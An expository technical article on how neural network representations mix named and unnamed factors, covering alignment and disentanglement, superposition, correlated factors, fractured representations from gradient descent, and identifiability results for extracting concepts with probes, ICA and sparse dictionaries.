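# How learned representations mix interpretable and non-interpretable factors, and how to extract human concepts from them

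## What it means for a representation to mix interpretable and other factors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each later layer computes a new vector from the previous one until the network produces an answer. The vector computed at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and its entries are the activations of the layer's units. A representation carries information about factors, which are properties of the input that can vary, such as the shape of an object, the light falling on it, and the material of its surface. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, offered a rough test that a property counts as a factor if someone could find a way to change it without changing the others.

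A concept is a factor that a given group of people can name and recognise. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more loosely, defining a concept as a unit of knowledge, which allows for machine concepts that no person has. Under the narrower definition, those are unnamed factors. Entanglement is the encoding of several factors in the same unit or along the same direction, so that reading or changing one also partly reads or changes another. It becomes a problem for interpretation when one of the entangled factors has a name and the other does not.

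Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept's true label carries. The dSprites dataset contains 737,280 artificial images of a single white sprite on a black background, each fully determined by five factors: shape (three values), size (six), rotation (forty), and horizontal and vertical position (thirty-two each). In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) trained a model with labels for shape, size and rotation but not position, on images in which the sprite hardly left the centre. Then they let the sprite move and tried to sort the images by position using only the units for the three labelled factors. Those units would not have helped if they had encoded only their own concepts, but the standard design scored 80 percent on a scale where zero means guessing.

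The standard design in that experiment was a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Two other tools work on a model that is already trained. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a concept label such as "square" from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For instance, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rewrote vectors of 4,096 activations from the language model Llama2-7B in terms of 16,384 possible features.

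### The world, the machine and the person

To judge whether a unit should be called "size", we need an account of where that name comes from. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give one in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, using three sets of variables. The factors of the world, G, cause an input. The machine encodes the input as its representation, M. A person looking at the same input encodes it as H, a private vocabulary of concepts, and attaches names to the elements of H.

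H can lack factors that are in G. Wavelengths of light help cause a photograph, so they belong to G, but a colour-blind observer cannot tell some of them apart and has no concept in H that distinguishes them. The biology that ripens an apple also belongs to G, but most people know nothing about it and judge ripeness by redness. H also varies from person to person. The term "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. Calling a representation interpretable therefore requires saying to whom. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that interpretability depends on the user, but by a different argument. It defines a function as interpretable to a user if running the function and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and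 letting the user work out the output.

Marconato and colleagues call M aligned when a person's names can be transferred to the machine without changing their meaning. They imagine a user who can turn a knob for each interpretable factor and watch how the units respond. Two conditions make it possible to match units to factors.

- **Separation.** Each unit meant to be interpretable has one interpretable factor of its own. As long as that factor stays fixed, the unit does not change, whatever anyone does to the other factors, named or unnamed.
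- **Monotonicity.** As the factor increases, the unit's average value moves in one direction only. In symbols, the unit's value is *m* = μ(*g*, *n*), where *g* is the factor and *n* is independent noise, and the average of μ over the noise either rises throughout or falls throughout as *g* grows.

A unit that computes size plus a little horizontal position fails on separation. The CBM in the sprite experiment also fails on separation once the sprite leaves the centre.

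Marconato and colleagues prove that separation is equivalent to what the field calls disentanglement, so alignment is the stronger property. The extra strength is useful because a disentangled unit can still be hard to interpret. If the six sprite sizes are numbered from 1 to 6, a unit might take the values 3, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for them. This unit depends only on size, so it is perfectly disentangled, but a user who sees its value rise cannot tell whether the sprite grew or shrank. A unit could even take the same value for the smallest and largest sprites and still count as disentangled, since it would respond only to size. A flexible classifier could easily decode the unit with shuffled values, which is one reason why a high decoding score does not establish that a person can understand what a unit does.

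Shape doesn't fit this scheme easily, because three shapes have no natural order for a single unit to follow. A model would normally use three units, one for each shape. Marconato and colleagues allow for this by stating their conditions for blocks of units. A block may encode one factor, or a few factors that belong together, provided that no other factor affects it and a person can anticipate how it will change. Horizontal and vertical position could share a block, as they do in polar coordinates, but nose shape and the colour of the sky probably could not. Duplicate units are also allowed. If one unit holds a temperature in Celsius and another holds it in Fahrenheit, both can be named "temperature".

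Communication can work without perfect alignment. People can talk without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs an aligned "red" but not an aligned "blue". Communication can also fail despite perfect alignment, because a tired or overloaded reader can misread the explanation.

### Factors outside the vocabulary

Non-interpretable factors, those with no counterpart in the vocabulary in use, are of several kinds. Many are nuisances, which the task at hand does not need. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that has to grasp an object, for which shape and position matter and colour is a nuisance. The same robot would need colour if it had to point at everything red. Similarly, the sprite's position is a nuisance to anyone classifying shapes but the only factor that matters to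 anyone sorting by location. It counts as non-interpretable only because the labels leave it out, even though everybody has a word for it. Training features to be invariant to a factor discards information that a later task may need, so Bengio preferred to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical.

Other factors have no name yet, but some people can learn them. Schut and colleagues looked for such factors in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted directions from its representation, kept those that carried information absent from human games and that another program could learn to use, and showed example positions to four of the world's best grandmasters. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Because the group was so small and so unusually skilled, the result doesn't show that most people could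 learn these factors.

Other factors have no easy human counterpart. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people cannot reason about but that change a model's output, and to prompts in which one meaningless word drastically alters the response. It is often unclear in advance whether a factor merely lacks a name or is beyond human understanding. The researchers take the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol as a sign of a pattern that people had not thought of and did not yet understand, and the only way to find out whether people can understand it is to try to teach it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that concepts people and machines seem to share, such as sentiment, will turn out to differ on close inspection. If they are right,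 even a unit whose name is well supported may differ from the human concept in cases nobody has checked.

### Units, spaces and interventions

Mixing is most visible in single units. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it helps represent several concepts, and Huang and colleagues note that this rules out simply finding one neuron for each concept. This mixing need not be a serious problem, because each factor can still have its own direction, even if that direction doesn't line up with a single unit. For example, suppose one unit encodes size plus horizontal position and another encodes size minus horizontal position. Half their sum is size, and half their difference is position.

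Mixing across the whole space is harder to undo, because no direction tracks size without also tracking position. In the extreme case, a layer keeps only the sum of size and position, so nobody can recover either one. In a milder case, the layer keeps the information, but only a complicated function can extract it. That falls short of Bengio's standard for disentanglement, under which a simple transformation, ideally one that uses few elements of the representation, should be enough to predict the factor. Huang and colleagues warn that a given model may not represent two attributes separably, and they treat that outcome as a finding about how the model organises information.

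A representation can appear to separate factors in both respects, yet intervening on one factor can still change others. The usual intervention is steering, which means adding to or overwriting a direction or feature in the activations to change what the model does. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained SAEs on the activations of two small language models. Judged by correlation, most features were sensitive to only one concept. But when the researchers set the top feature for each concept to five times its maximum, a probe on the final layer showed that many unrelated concepts had changed too.

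When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so each feature was producing its own side effects rather than interfering with the other. The strength of the steering may account for part of these side effects. But selective control failed for most concepts even in an easy setting, with only four concepts and an artificial grammar.

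### Correlated factors

Factors can be correlated in the data without being mixed in the representation. Suter and colleagues imagine 3D printers that can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape then predicts colour, but repainting an object does not change its shape. The same could hold for sprites if the large ones were mostly on the right. In the notation of causal inference, *p*(size | position) would differ from *p*(size), but *p*(size | do(position)) would equal it, where "do" marks a change imposed from outside. A unit for size and a unit for position would be correlated across such a dataset, but each could still fully satisfy the separation condition.

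A correlation between two units is weak evidence that they mix factors, and training to remove the correlation can damage the representation. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can place correlated factors in statistically independent subspaces, even when every factor is labeled. It argues instead for conditional independence, meaning independence among cases that have the same value of another variable.

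Training may mix correlated factors even when a model could represent them separately. According to *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), if the true factors are correlated, a generative model that assumes independent factors can never reach the best possible likelihood with a disentangled representation. Training for likelihood therefore favors an entangled one. Methods applied to already trained models are less constrained by correlation. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the probes' results held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the probes' training data passed about 0.5.

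When two factors are perfectly correlated, the data can't distinguish them. Barbiero and colleagues formally define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions and the descriptions are exactly those true of all the objects. In a collection where every square is large and every large sprite is square, "square" by itself fails this definition because "large" is also true of every square. Only "large and square" passes, and separating the two requires a small square or a large sprite of another shape.

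### What an extraction has to deliver

Someone may extract "size" from a model to read its value, to control the model's behavior, or to explain how the model works, and success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

A correct reading of size changes only with size, even on inputs unlike the labelled ones. The sprite experiment failed here because position barely varied in the labelled examples. More labels can fix this, but a badly mixed representation may need a great many. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching a representation to a person's vocabulary of ℓ yes-or-no concepts can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the two are not aligned, and a number proportional to ℓ if they are. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with about ten.

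A feature gives control over a concept only if changing the feature changes that concept and leaves others alone. Huang and colleagues test for this by giving a language model a prompt about which continent Paris is in, then replacing the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same replacement, a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should still produce "French". If both answers change, the feature represents language as well as continent.

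A complete explanation accounts for everything the model's answer depends on, and separating the known concepts from other factors can reveal what an explanation leaves out. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind a task into known and unknown ones, and notes that a CBM built on the known ones may lose accuracy when the task depends strongly on the unknown ones. In the sprites example, if the answer depends on position alone, a bottleneck that encodes only shape and size can do no better than guess. If a bottleneck labeled with shape and size does better, it is also using information that its labels don't cover.

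## Why training produces mixed representations

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well, and the score does not depend on whether a factor such as size has its own unit or direction. Factors can therefore become mixed in several ways. A layer may represent them along directions that don't line up with its units, or it may have fewer dimensions than factors. The training data may seldom vary one factor without another. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, may also reach a solution that mixes factors even though one that separates them exists. These four causes call for different remedies, which are, respectively, changing axes, decoding more cleverly, collecting other data and training differently.

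### Choice of axes

Let *c* be a named concept, such as size, and *u* a factor with no name. Suppose a layer has two units with the activations

*h* = (*c* + *u*, *c* − *u*)/√2.

Both units mix *c* with *u*, as in the earlier example of size and horizontal position. But projecting *h* onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (*c* + *u*)/2 + (*c* − *u*)/2 = *c*, and projecting it onto (1, −1)/√2 gives *u*. The two factors still lie at right angles to each other, at 45 degrees to the units. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of theory and methods, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a 45-degree rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic purely because of the coordinate system.

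In many layers, the training error does not depend on which set of axes the network uses. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply every activation vector in such a layer by an invertible matrix *M*, and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, each unit responds to something different, but the network's output stays the same for every input, and so does its error. These layers have no "privileged basis". Examples are word embeddings and the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) reads from and adds to.

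An activation function can make some rotations of a layer work better than others. ReLU, for example, sets negative entries to zero and keeps positive ones. Because it acts on each unit separately, rotating the activations before it and rotating them back afterwards changes the result. If each factor has its own unit, an input with *c* = 0 and *u* = 1 gives activations (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the unit for *c* stays at zero. In the rotated layer, the same input gives about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). The direction for *c*, (1, 1)/√2, then gives 0.5 even though *c* is 0. A network can therefore benefit from aligning non-negative factors with its units. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is only an incentive, and many neurons in layers with activation functions are polysemantic anyway.

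If the choice of axes is the only problem, the fix is simple, because a linear probe trained on enough labels for *c* will find its direction. Without labels, the direction is much harder to find, because an impossibility theorem rules out identifying the right axes from unlabelled data alone unless we make additional assumptions.

### More factors than dimensions

A layer with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles, so if it has to hold more than *m* factors, no rotation can give each factor its own dimension. In superposition, the layer holds the extra factors by letting directions overlap. Researchers had speculated about superposition before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small trained networks, and their toy model is still the starting point for the theory.

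Three factors in a plane are enough to see how it works. Give them directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The layer stores *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃, where each *f* is the value of a factor and is never negative. Projecting *h* onto a factor's direction gives a reading of that factor. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so each active factor subtracts half its value from the readings of the other two, an effect called interference.

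Shi and colleagues calculate the readings for different numbers of active factors. If only the first factor is active, with value *t*, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right. If two factors are active at *t*, each reads as *t*/2. If all three are active at *t*, their contributions cancel and *h* is zero, as it is when no factor is active, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

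How often sharing causes errors therefore depends on how often factors coincide. Suppose each factor is on independently with probability *p*, and off otherwise. The three-way code makes a mistake when two or more factors are on, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Giving two factors a dimension each and dropping the third causes a mistake whenever the third is on, which happens with probability *p*. If factors are on one percent of the time, sharing fails on about 0.03 percent of inputs and dropping a factor fails on one percent. The two strategies fail equally often at *p* = 1/2, and above that sharing is worse.

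Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in networks that learned how to arrange the factors themselves. They trained a network to compress artificial factors of differing importance into a smaller layer, then reconstruct them through a ReLU. With five factors and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important factors, at right angles, when every factor was always active. When each factor was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four factors in two pairs, with the factors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

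A network without the ReLU never does this. Up to constants, its error is

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of factor *i*. The first sum is the cost of leaving factors out and the second is the cost of interference. For a linear network, storing more factors than there are dimensions never lowers the total. ReLU changes the balance because it makes negative interference free whenever a single factor is active, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference, at the price of shrinking the true signal.

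More recent theory explicitly defines superposition in terms of the decoder used to recover the factors. In the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, factors are in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. For example, a layer might store two independent on/off factors, each on with probability *p*, in a single dimension as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A ReLU decoder then explains a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each factor's variance, or about 99 percent when *p* is 0.01, while the best linear decoder explains half, however rare the factors are. A mediocre score from a linear probe is thus poor evidence that a concept is missing from a layer. The type of decoder also matters in large layers. For a single linear map to read every combination of *k* active factors, the layer's width must grow nearly as *k*². If the directions are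 suitable, a width roughly proportional to *k* is enough for a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of the activations.

It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. Shi and colleagues use a geometric argument from toy models to predict that error falls in proportion to 1/*m*, and they report that measurements on language models fit this pattern, but nobody has established that superposition is the reason. Language models also represent some quantities along curves or in several dimensions, which do not fit the description of one direction per factor.

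In a model that uses superposition, the direction for a concept gives small false readings when unrelated factors are present, and steering along that direction also changes the readings of other factors. In the example, adding *w*₁ to the activations lowers the raw readings of the other two factors by 0.5 each. A decoder can correct for this interference by using the fact that each factor is rarely present, and a sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a decoder. A wider layer also reduces the need for superposition, but it does not guarantee that each unit will represent a single factor.

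### Factors that occur together

A network can represent factors in the same dimensions with little interference if they rarely occur together. It can also mix factors that nearly always occur together, because it gains little by telling them apart.

Suppose *c* and *u* each have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. Their scaled sum, (*c* + *u*)/√2, then has variance 1.9, and their scaled difference, (*c* − *u*)/√2, has variance 0.1, so the sum carries 95 percent of the total variance. A linear network trained to reconstruct its input keeps the directions with the most variance. If it has room for only one dimension here, it will keep the sum and discard the difference.

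A probe for *c* on such a layer would explain 95 percent of the variance in *c* when trained and tested on the same kind of data. On inputs where *c* and *u* varied independently, the same probe would explain only 50 percent, because half of what it measures is *u*. People usually discover the problem this way, when a probe that works well on ordinary data fails on unusual inputs where the concept appears without the factor that normally accompanies it.

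Shi and colleagues describe two possible effects of correlation. Factors that are often active together may need more separation because they interfere more often, or they may share similar directions so that each helps to reconstruct the other. Prieto and colleagues (2026) observed this sharing in networks with a tight bottleneck or a penalty on large weights, which arranged correlated factors in clusters and circles like those others had reported in language models. This arrangement encodes the factors efficiently but doesn't separate them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extract one alone.

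Factors can merge even when they are uncorrelated. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath calculated the best way to represent two important, frequently active factors in one dimension. In some cases, both factors get a weight near 0.71 with the same sign, so the layer stores only their sum.

To separate the factors, the network needs training examples in which they vary independently and an objective that depends on distinguishing them. If a layer has already discarded the distinction, the options are to use an earlier layer or train the network further. A related problem arises in bottleneck models with too few named concepts, because useful unnamed information can reach the answer only through the concept units.

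### The path of optimisation

Even with enough units and varied data, a network can mix factors by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many units as factors. Random starting weights sometimes placed several factors closest to the same unit, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations then kept them on that unit.

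In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues make a broader claim about the route a network takes to its solution. They compared networks that compute the same thing but arrived at it by different routes. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning that pixel's colour. Because the coordinates are the only input, one can compute a hidden unit's value at every pixel and display the unit's entire behaviour as an image.

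The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked as parents, and received a new generation with small random changes. Others could continue from any published picture, and nobody had to aim for a particular result. Over many generations, visitors bred pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network that generated each picture into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to copy the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

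The two skull networks have very different internal representations. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved skull network, one changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Similar changes in the trained networks distorted the picture, and a single weight often affected the apple's body, stem and colour together.

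Kumar and colleagues call the trained pattern a fractured entangled representation. "Entangled" has its usual sense, and "fractured" means that the network computes one regularity, such as the shared shape of the two halves of a face, in several unconnected places. They attribute the difference largely to the order in which features develop. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th generations, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished image, without requiring it to learn symmetry first.

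The comparison proves that a tidy solution existed in the space that gradient descent was searching. The disorder remained when the researchers used only ReLU units. It also remained when they viewed the layers along their principal components (the directions of greatest variance) or changed the weights in random directions, so a simple misalignment of axes is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence is still narrow. It rests on three pictures, and training a network on one picture puts little pressure on it to represent variations of that picture. People chose every ancestor of the evolved networks, and people like symmetry. Picbreeder also started with small networks and added units gradually, so the algorithm may explain part of the result. However, when Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same algorithm with a fixed target picture and no human choices, it produced larger, more bloated networks.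 In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents made the choices, and one skull they evolved changed smoothly under perturbation and was less fractured than a skull trained by gradient descent. This weakens the case that human choices contribute something special, although models trained on human pictures and text may well have learned human tastes.

For large models, the evidence is only suggestive. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but it may have learned either one general procedure or just more separate ones, and its answers don't show which.

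Two studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent need not produce mixed representations. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They scored a network by the share of its weights that they could perturb while a vision-language model still recognised the network's picture. They then repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units visibly more symmetric. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods all scored zero. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly on either side.

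Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead; two of them had also worked on the original comparison. They trained a second, small network alongside the first to compress the pattern of each hidden unit over the whole picture into two numbers and rebuild it. The main network then minimised

*L* = *L*(task) + λ*L*(reconstruction),

so that it had to draw the butterfly using units whose patterns were easy to compress. The researchers rescaled each pattern to a fixed variance, which stopped the main network from cheating by shrinking its activations. They also updated the small network only on the quarter of points it already rebuilt best, so that it would not learn to accommodate irregular patterns. The resulting units follow the butterfly's symmetry much more closely, though the judgement is by eye. In a separate test on division modulo 97, a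 related penalty let a small transformer generalise in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. That is a measurable benefit, but it concerns the speed of learning and does not show that a person could find a concept more easily.

If a concept is fractured, a probe may find one copy of it and miss the others, and an intervention on that copy will work in only some contexts. No change of axes at a single layer will merge the copies. The remedy is either to train the network differently or to test a candidate direction in enough contexts to find the missing copies.

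### Evidence that training can separate factors

Small transformers sometimes separate factors without being specifically trained to. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained them on artificial sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes emitted one of three symbols and two emitted one of four. The researchers replaced each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations with a single arbitrary number, so the five parts of a token such as 347 are not visible in the token itself. A start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433 tokens.

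To predict the next token well, a network has to track the state of every process, which it could do in two ways. A joint representation covers every combination of states. Each of the five processes needs three numbers, so the combinations need 3⁵ = 243. Because these numbers have a fixed total, they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation tracks each process separately. Three numbers with a fixed total vary in two dimensions, so five processes need ten. The factored representation loses no information as long as the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the current token is known, each one's state can be updated without reference to the others.

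The networks learned the factored form. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in their activations. After training, 11 were enough, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The result also held in a network with 480 dimensions per layer, which had ample room for the joint form. To test whether each process had its own region of the space, the researchers varied one process at a time and measured the dimensions that its activations occupied. The five counts added up to 14, and all the activations together occupied 12, so the regions barely overlapped. In another experiment, the processes were correlated because each depended on the ones before it in a chain, and the network still represented them separately.

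In a harder test, the researchers replaced some tokens at random. Nothing marks the replaced tokens, and they carry no information about any of the five processes. This links the best estimates of the five states, so a factored representation loses information that would improve prediction. At every noise level, the networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions, the factored form, within a few hundred training steps. With 20 percent noise they stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise they later expanded into more dimensions, and the networks recovered the lost accuracy. The factored form came first even where it predicted worse, so the networks can't have learned it just because it had the lowest error. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards it. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, showed the same tendency, but less clearly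 as they grew wider.

These results contradict the idea that gradient descent always mixes factors, but they don't rule out most of the causes of mixing. Each process has its own small subspace, but nothing aligns that subspace with individual units. All five processes are active at every step and need only ten dimensions in total, so the network doesn't need superposition. Factoring also helps this network far more than it would help the networks Kumar and colleagues studied, because this one has to handle hundreds of combinations of the same few parts, while theirs were given a single picture of a skull with no variations.

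Language has many more than five factors, and nobody has a list of them. Shai and colleagues could identify the subspace for a process because they had built the process and could hold the other four fixed. They note that finding such subspaces in a model whose factors are unknown will require new tools.

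## When mixed factors can be separated at all

When nobody knows a model's factors in advance, they must be inferred from its inputs and activations, which several different sets of factors may explain equally well. Factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. The first practical step in extracting a concept is therefore to decide what extra information will tell the factors apart. Without that information, a better algorithm or more data of the same kind won't help.

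### Why unlabelled data is not enough

Take a named concept *c* and an unnamed factor *u*, and suppose they are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

*a* = (*c* + *u*)/√2, *b* = (*u* − *c*)/√2.

*a* and *b* both have mean zero and variance one, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so *a* and *b* are also independent standard Gaussians. On a scatter plot, the values of *c* and *u* form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

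Suppose a program draws images from *c* and *u*. Another program could compute *c* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 from *a* and *b*, then draw the same images with the same frequencies. We can't tell from the images which pair of factors produced them, however many we collect.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends far beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible transformations keep the joint distribution exactly as it was but make every new factor depend on every old one. The proof turns the general case into the Gaussian one:

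1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result so that every coordinate mixes with every other.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For example, a sprite at the 90th percentile for size and the 50th for position is at about the 82nd and 18th percentiles for the new factors produced by the 45-degree rotation. If only its position changes, to the 90th percentile, both new factors change, to about the 97th and 50th. A method that uses only images must give the same answer whichever pair of factors is the true one, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

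Despite the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its built-in preferences, called inductive biases, happen to match the way the data arose. It is hard to know when this has happened. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), they report that the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the results, and that settings that had worked well on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3 percent of the time. They found no way to tell a good training run from a bad one without labels.

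### Which mixtures survive the assumptions

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a theorem for checking whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to make concepts identifiable. It separates assumptions about the concepts, such as independence, from assumptions about the mixing, which is the way the concepts produce activations. Suppose someone transforms the true concepts and adjusts the mixing so that the activations stay the same. Nobody can detect the change if the new concepts and the new mixing still satisfy their respective assumptions. The concepts are therefore identifiable if the only transformations allowed by both kinds of assumption are harmless.

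Suppose two independent concepts, each with variance one, are mixed linearly without losing information. The mixing assumption alone allows the recovered concepts to differ from the true ones by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. Only rotations and reflections can preserve both independence and unit variance, and if the concepts are Gaussian, all of them do. If we also assume that at most one concept is Gaussian, the remaining possibilities are swapping the concepts and reversing their signs. Squires and Ravikumar list only the swaps, but reversing a sign also preserves independence and variance. A recovered "size" may therefore decrease as the sprite grows, so someone has to check its direction.

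Without the assumption of linear mixing, the percentile transformation is in the intersection too, and the concepts are unidentifiable again, whatever their distributions.

### Independent factors

To see why non-Gaussian factors are easier to separate, suppose *c* and *u* are each uniform between −1 and 1. Their scatter plot fills a square. After the 45-degree rotation, it fills a diamond, and the coordinates *a* and *b* depend on each other, because *b* must be zero whenever *a* is at its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the directions that remove this dependence.

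Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, applied this classical result to models that are already trained. If the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the activations are an invertible linear function of them, ICA recovers every factor up to order and scale, using only unlabelled inputs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions at right angles, can recover factors that are only uncorrelated, even Gaussian ones, but their variances must differ and the model must store them at right angles, which Leemann and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

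They tested ICA on factors that are not independent, using an image classifier trained on artificial scenes that vary in properties such as wall colour and object shape. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each recovered direction predicts exactly one true factor and vice versa. With uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65 and the classifier's own units scored 0.29. When they correlated the floor and background colours, ICA's score fell to 0.31. ICA still returned a full set of directions, so a user who didn't know the true factors would have had no obvious sign of the problem.

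Leemann and colleagues separate correlated factors by how each one affects the image, rather than by how the factors are distributed. Their method, disjoint mechanism analysis, requires small changes to different factors to affect different pixels, although the pixels can vary from image to image. It calculates how sensitive each direction in the activations is to each pixel, then searches for directions that are sensitive to different pixels. The method is guaranteed to separate factors with any distribution and any correlation short of perfect, provided that the model encodes the factors linearly and ignores changes in the image that no factor could cause.

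A related method, independent mechanism analysis, lets the pixels affected by different factors overlap as long as the factors' patterns of change are at right angles. This allows for factors such as an object's colour and width, which affect some of the same pixels. Because this condition is weaker, the method also requires the relative strengths of the factors' effects to differ between at least two images. Otherwise, if one factor controls the left half of the sky and another controls the right half, the method could just as well return factors for the upper and lower halves.

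The researchers tried both methods on four kinds of generative model, each trained on three datasets with different pairs of correlated factors. In 11 of the 12 cases, at least one of the two methods beat ICA, PCA and the model's own units. Disjoint mechanism analysis improved on the model's units by at most 29 percent, from 0.50 to 0.64. Its highest score was 0.75, so the separation was far from complete. Real images only approximately satisfy either condition.

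### Sparse factors

These methods need at least as many dimensions as factors. A layer that uses superposition has fewer dimensions than factors. In that case, researchers usually also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few factors are active on any one input.

The guarantee depends on the dictionary, the list of directions that represent the factors. The dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. If at most *s* factors are active at once and the spark is greater than 2*s*, each activation vector can be written in only one way as a weighted sum of *s* or fewer directions. If there were two different ways, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*s* directions that equals zero without all the weights being zero, so the spark would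 be at most 2*s*.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three add up to zero. That is enough for one active factor, which requires a spark above 2, but not for two, which require a spark above 4. For example, if factors can be negative, setting the first two to 1 gives the same activations as setting only the third to −1, because *w*₁ + *w*₂ = −*w*₃.

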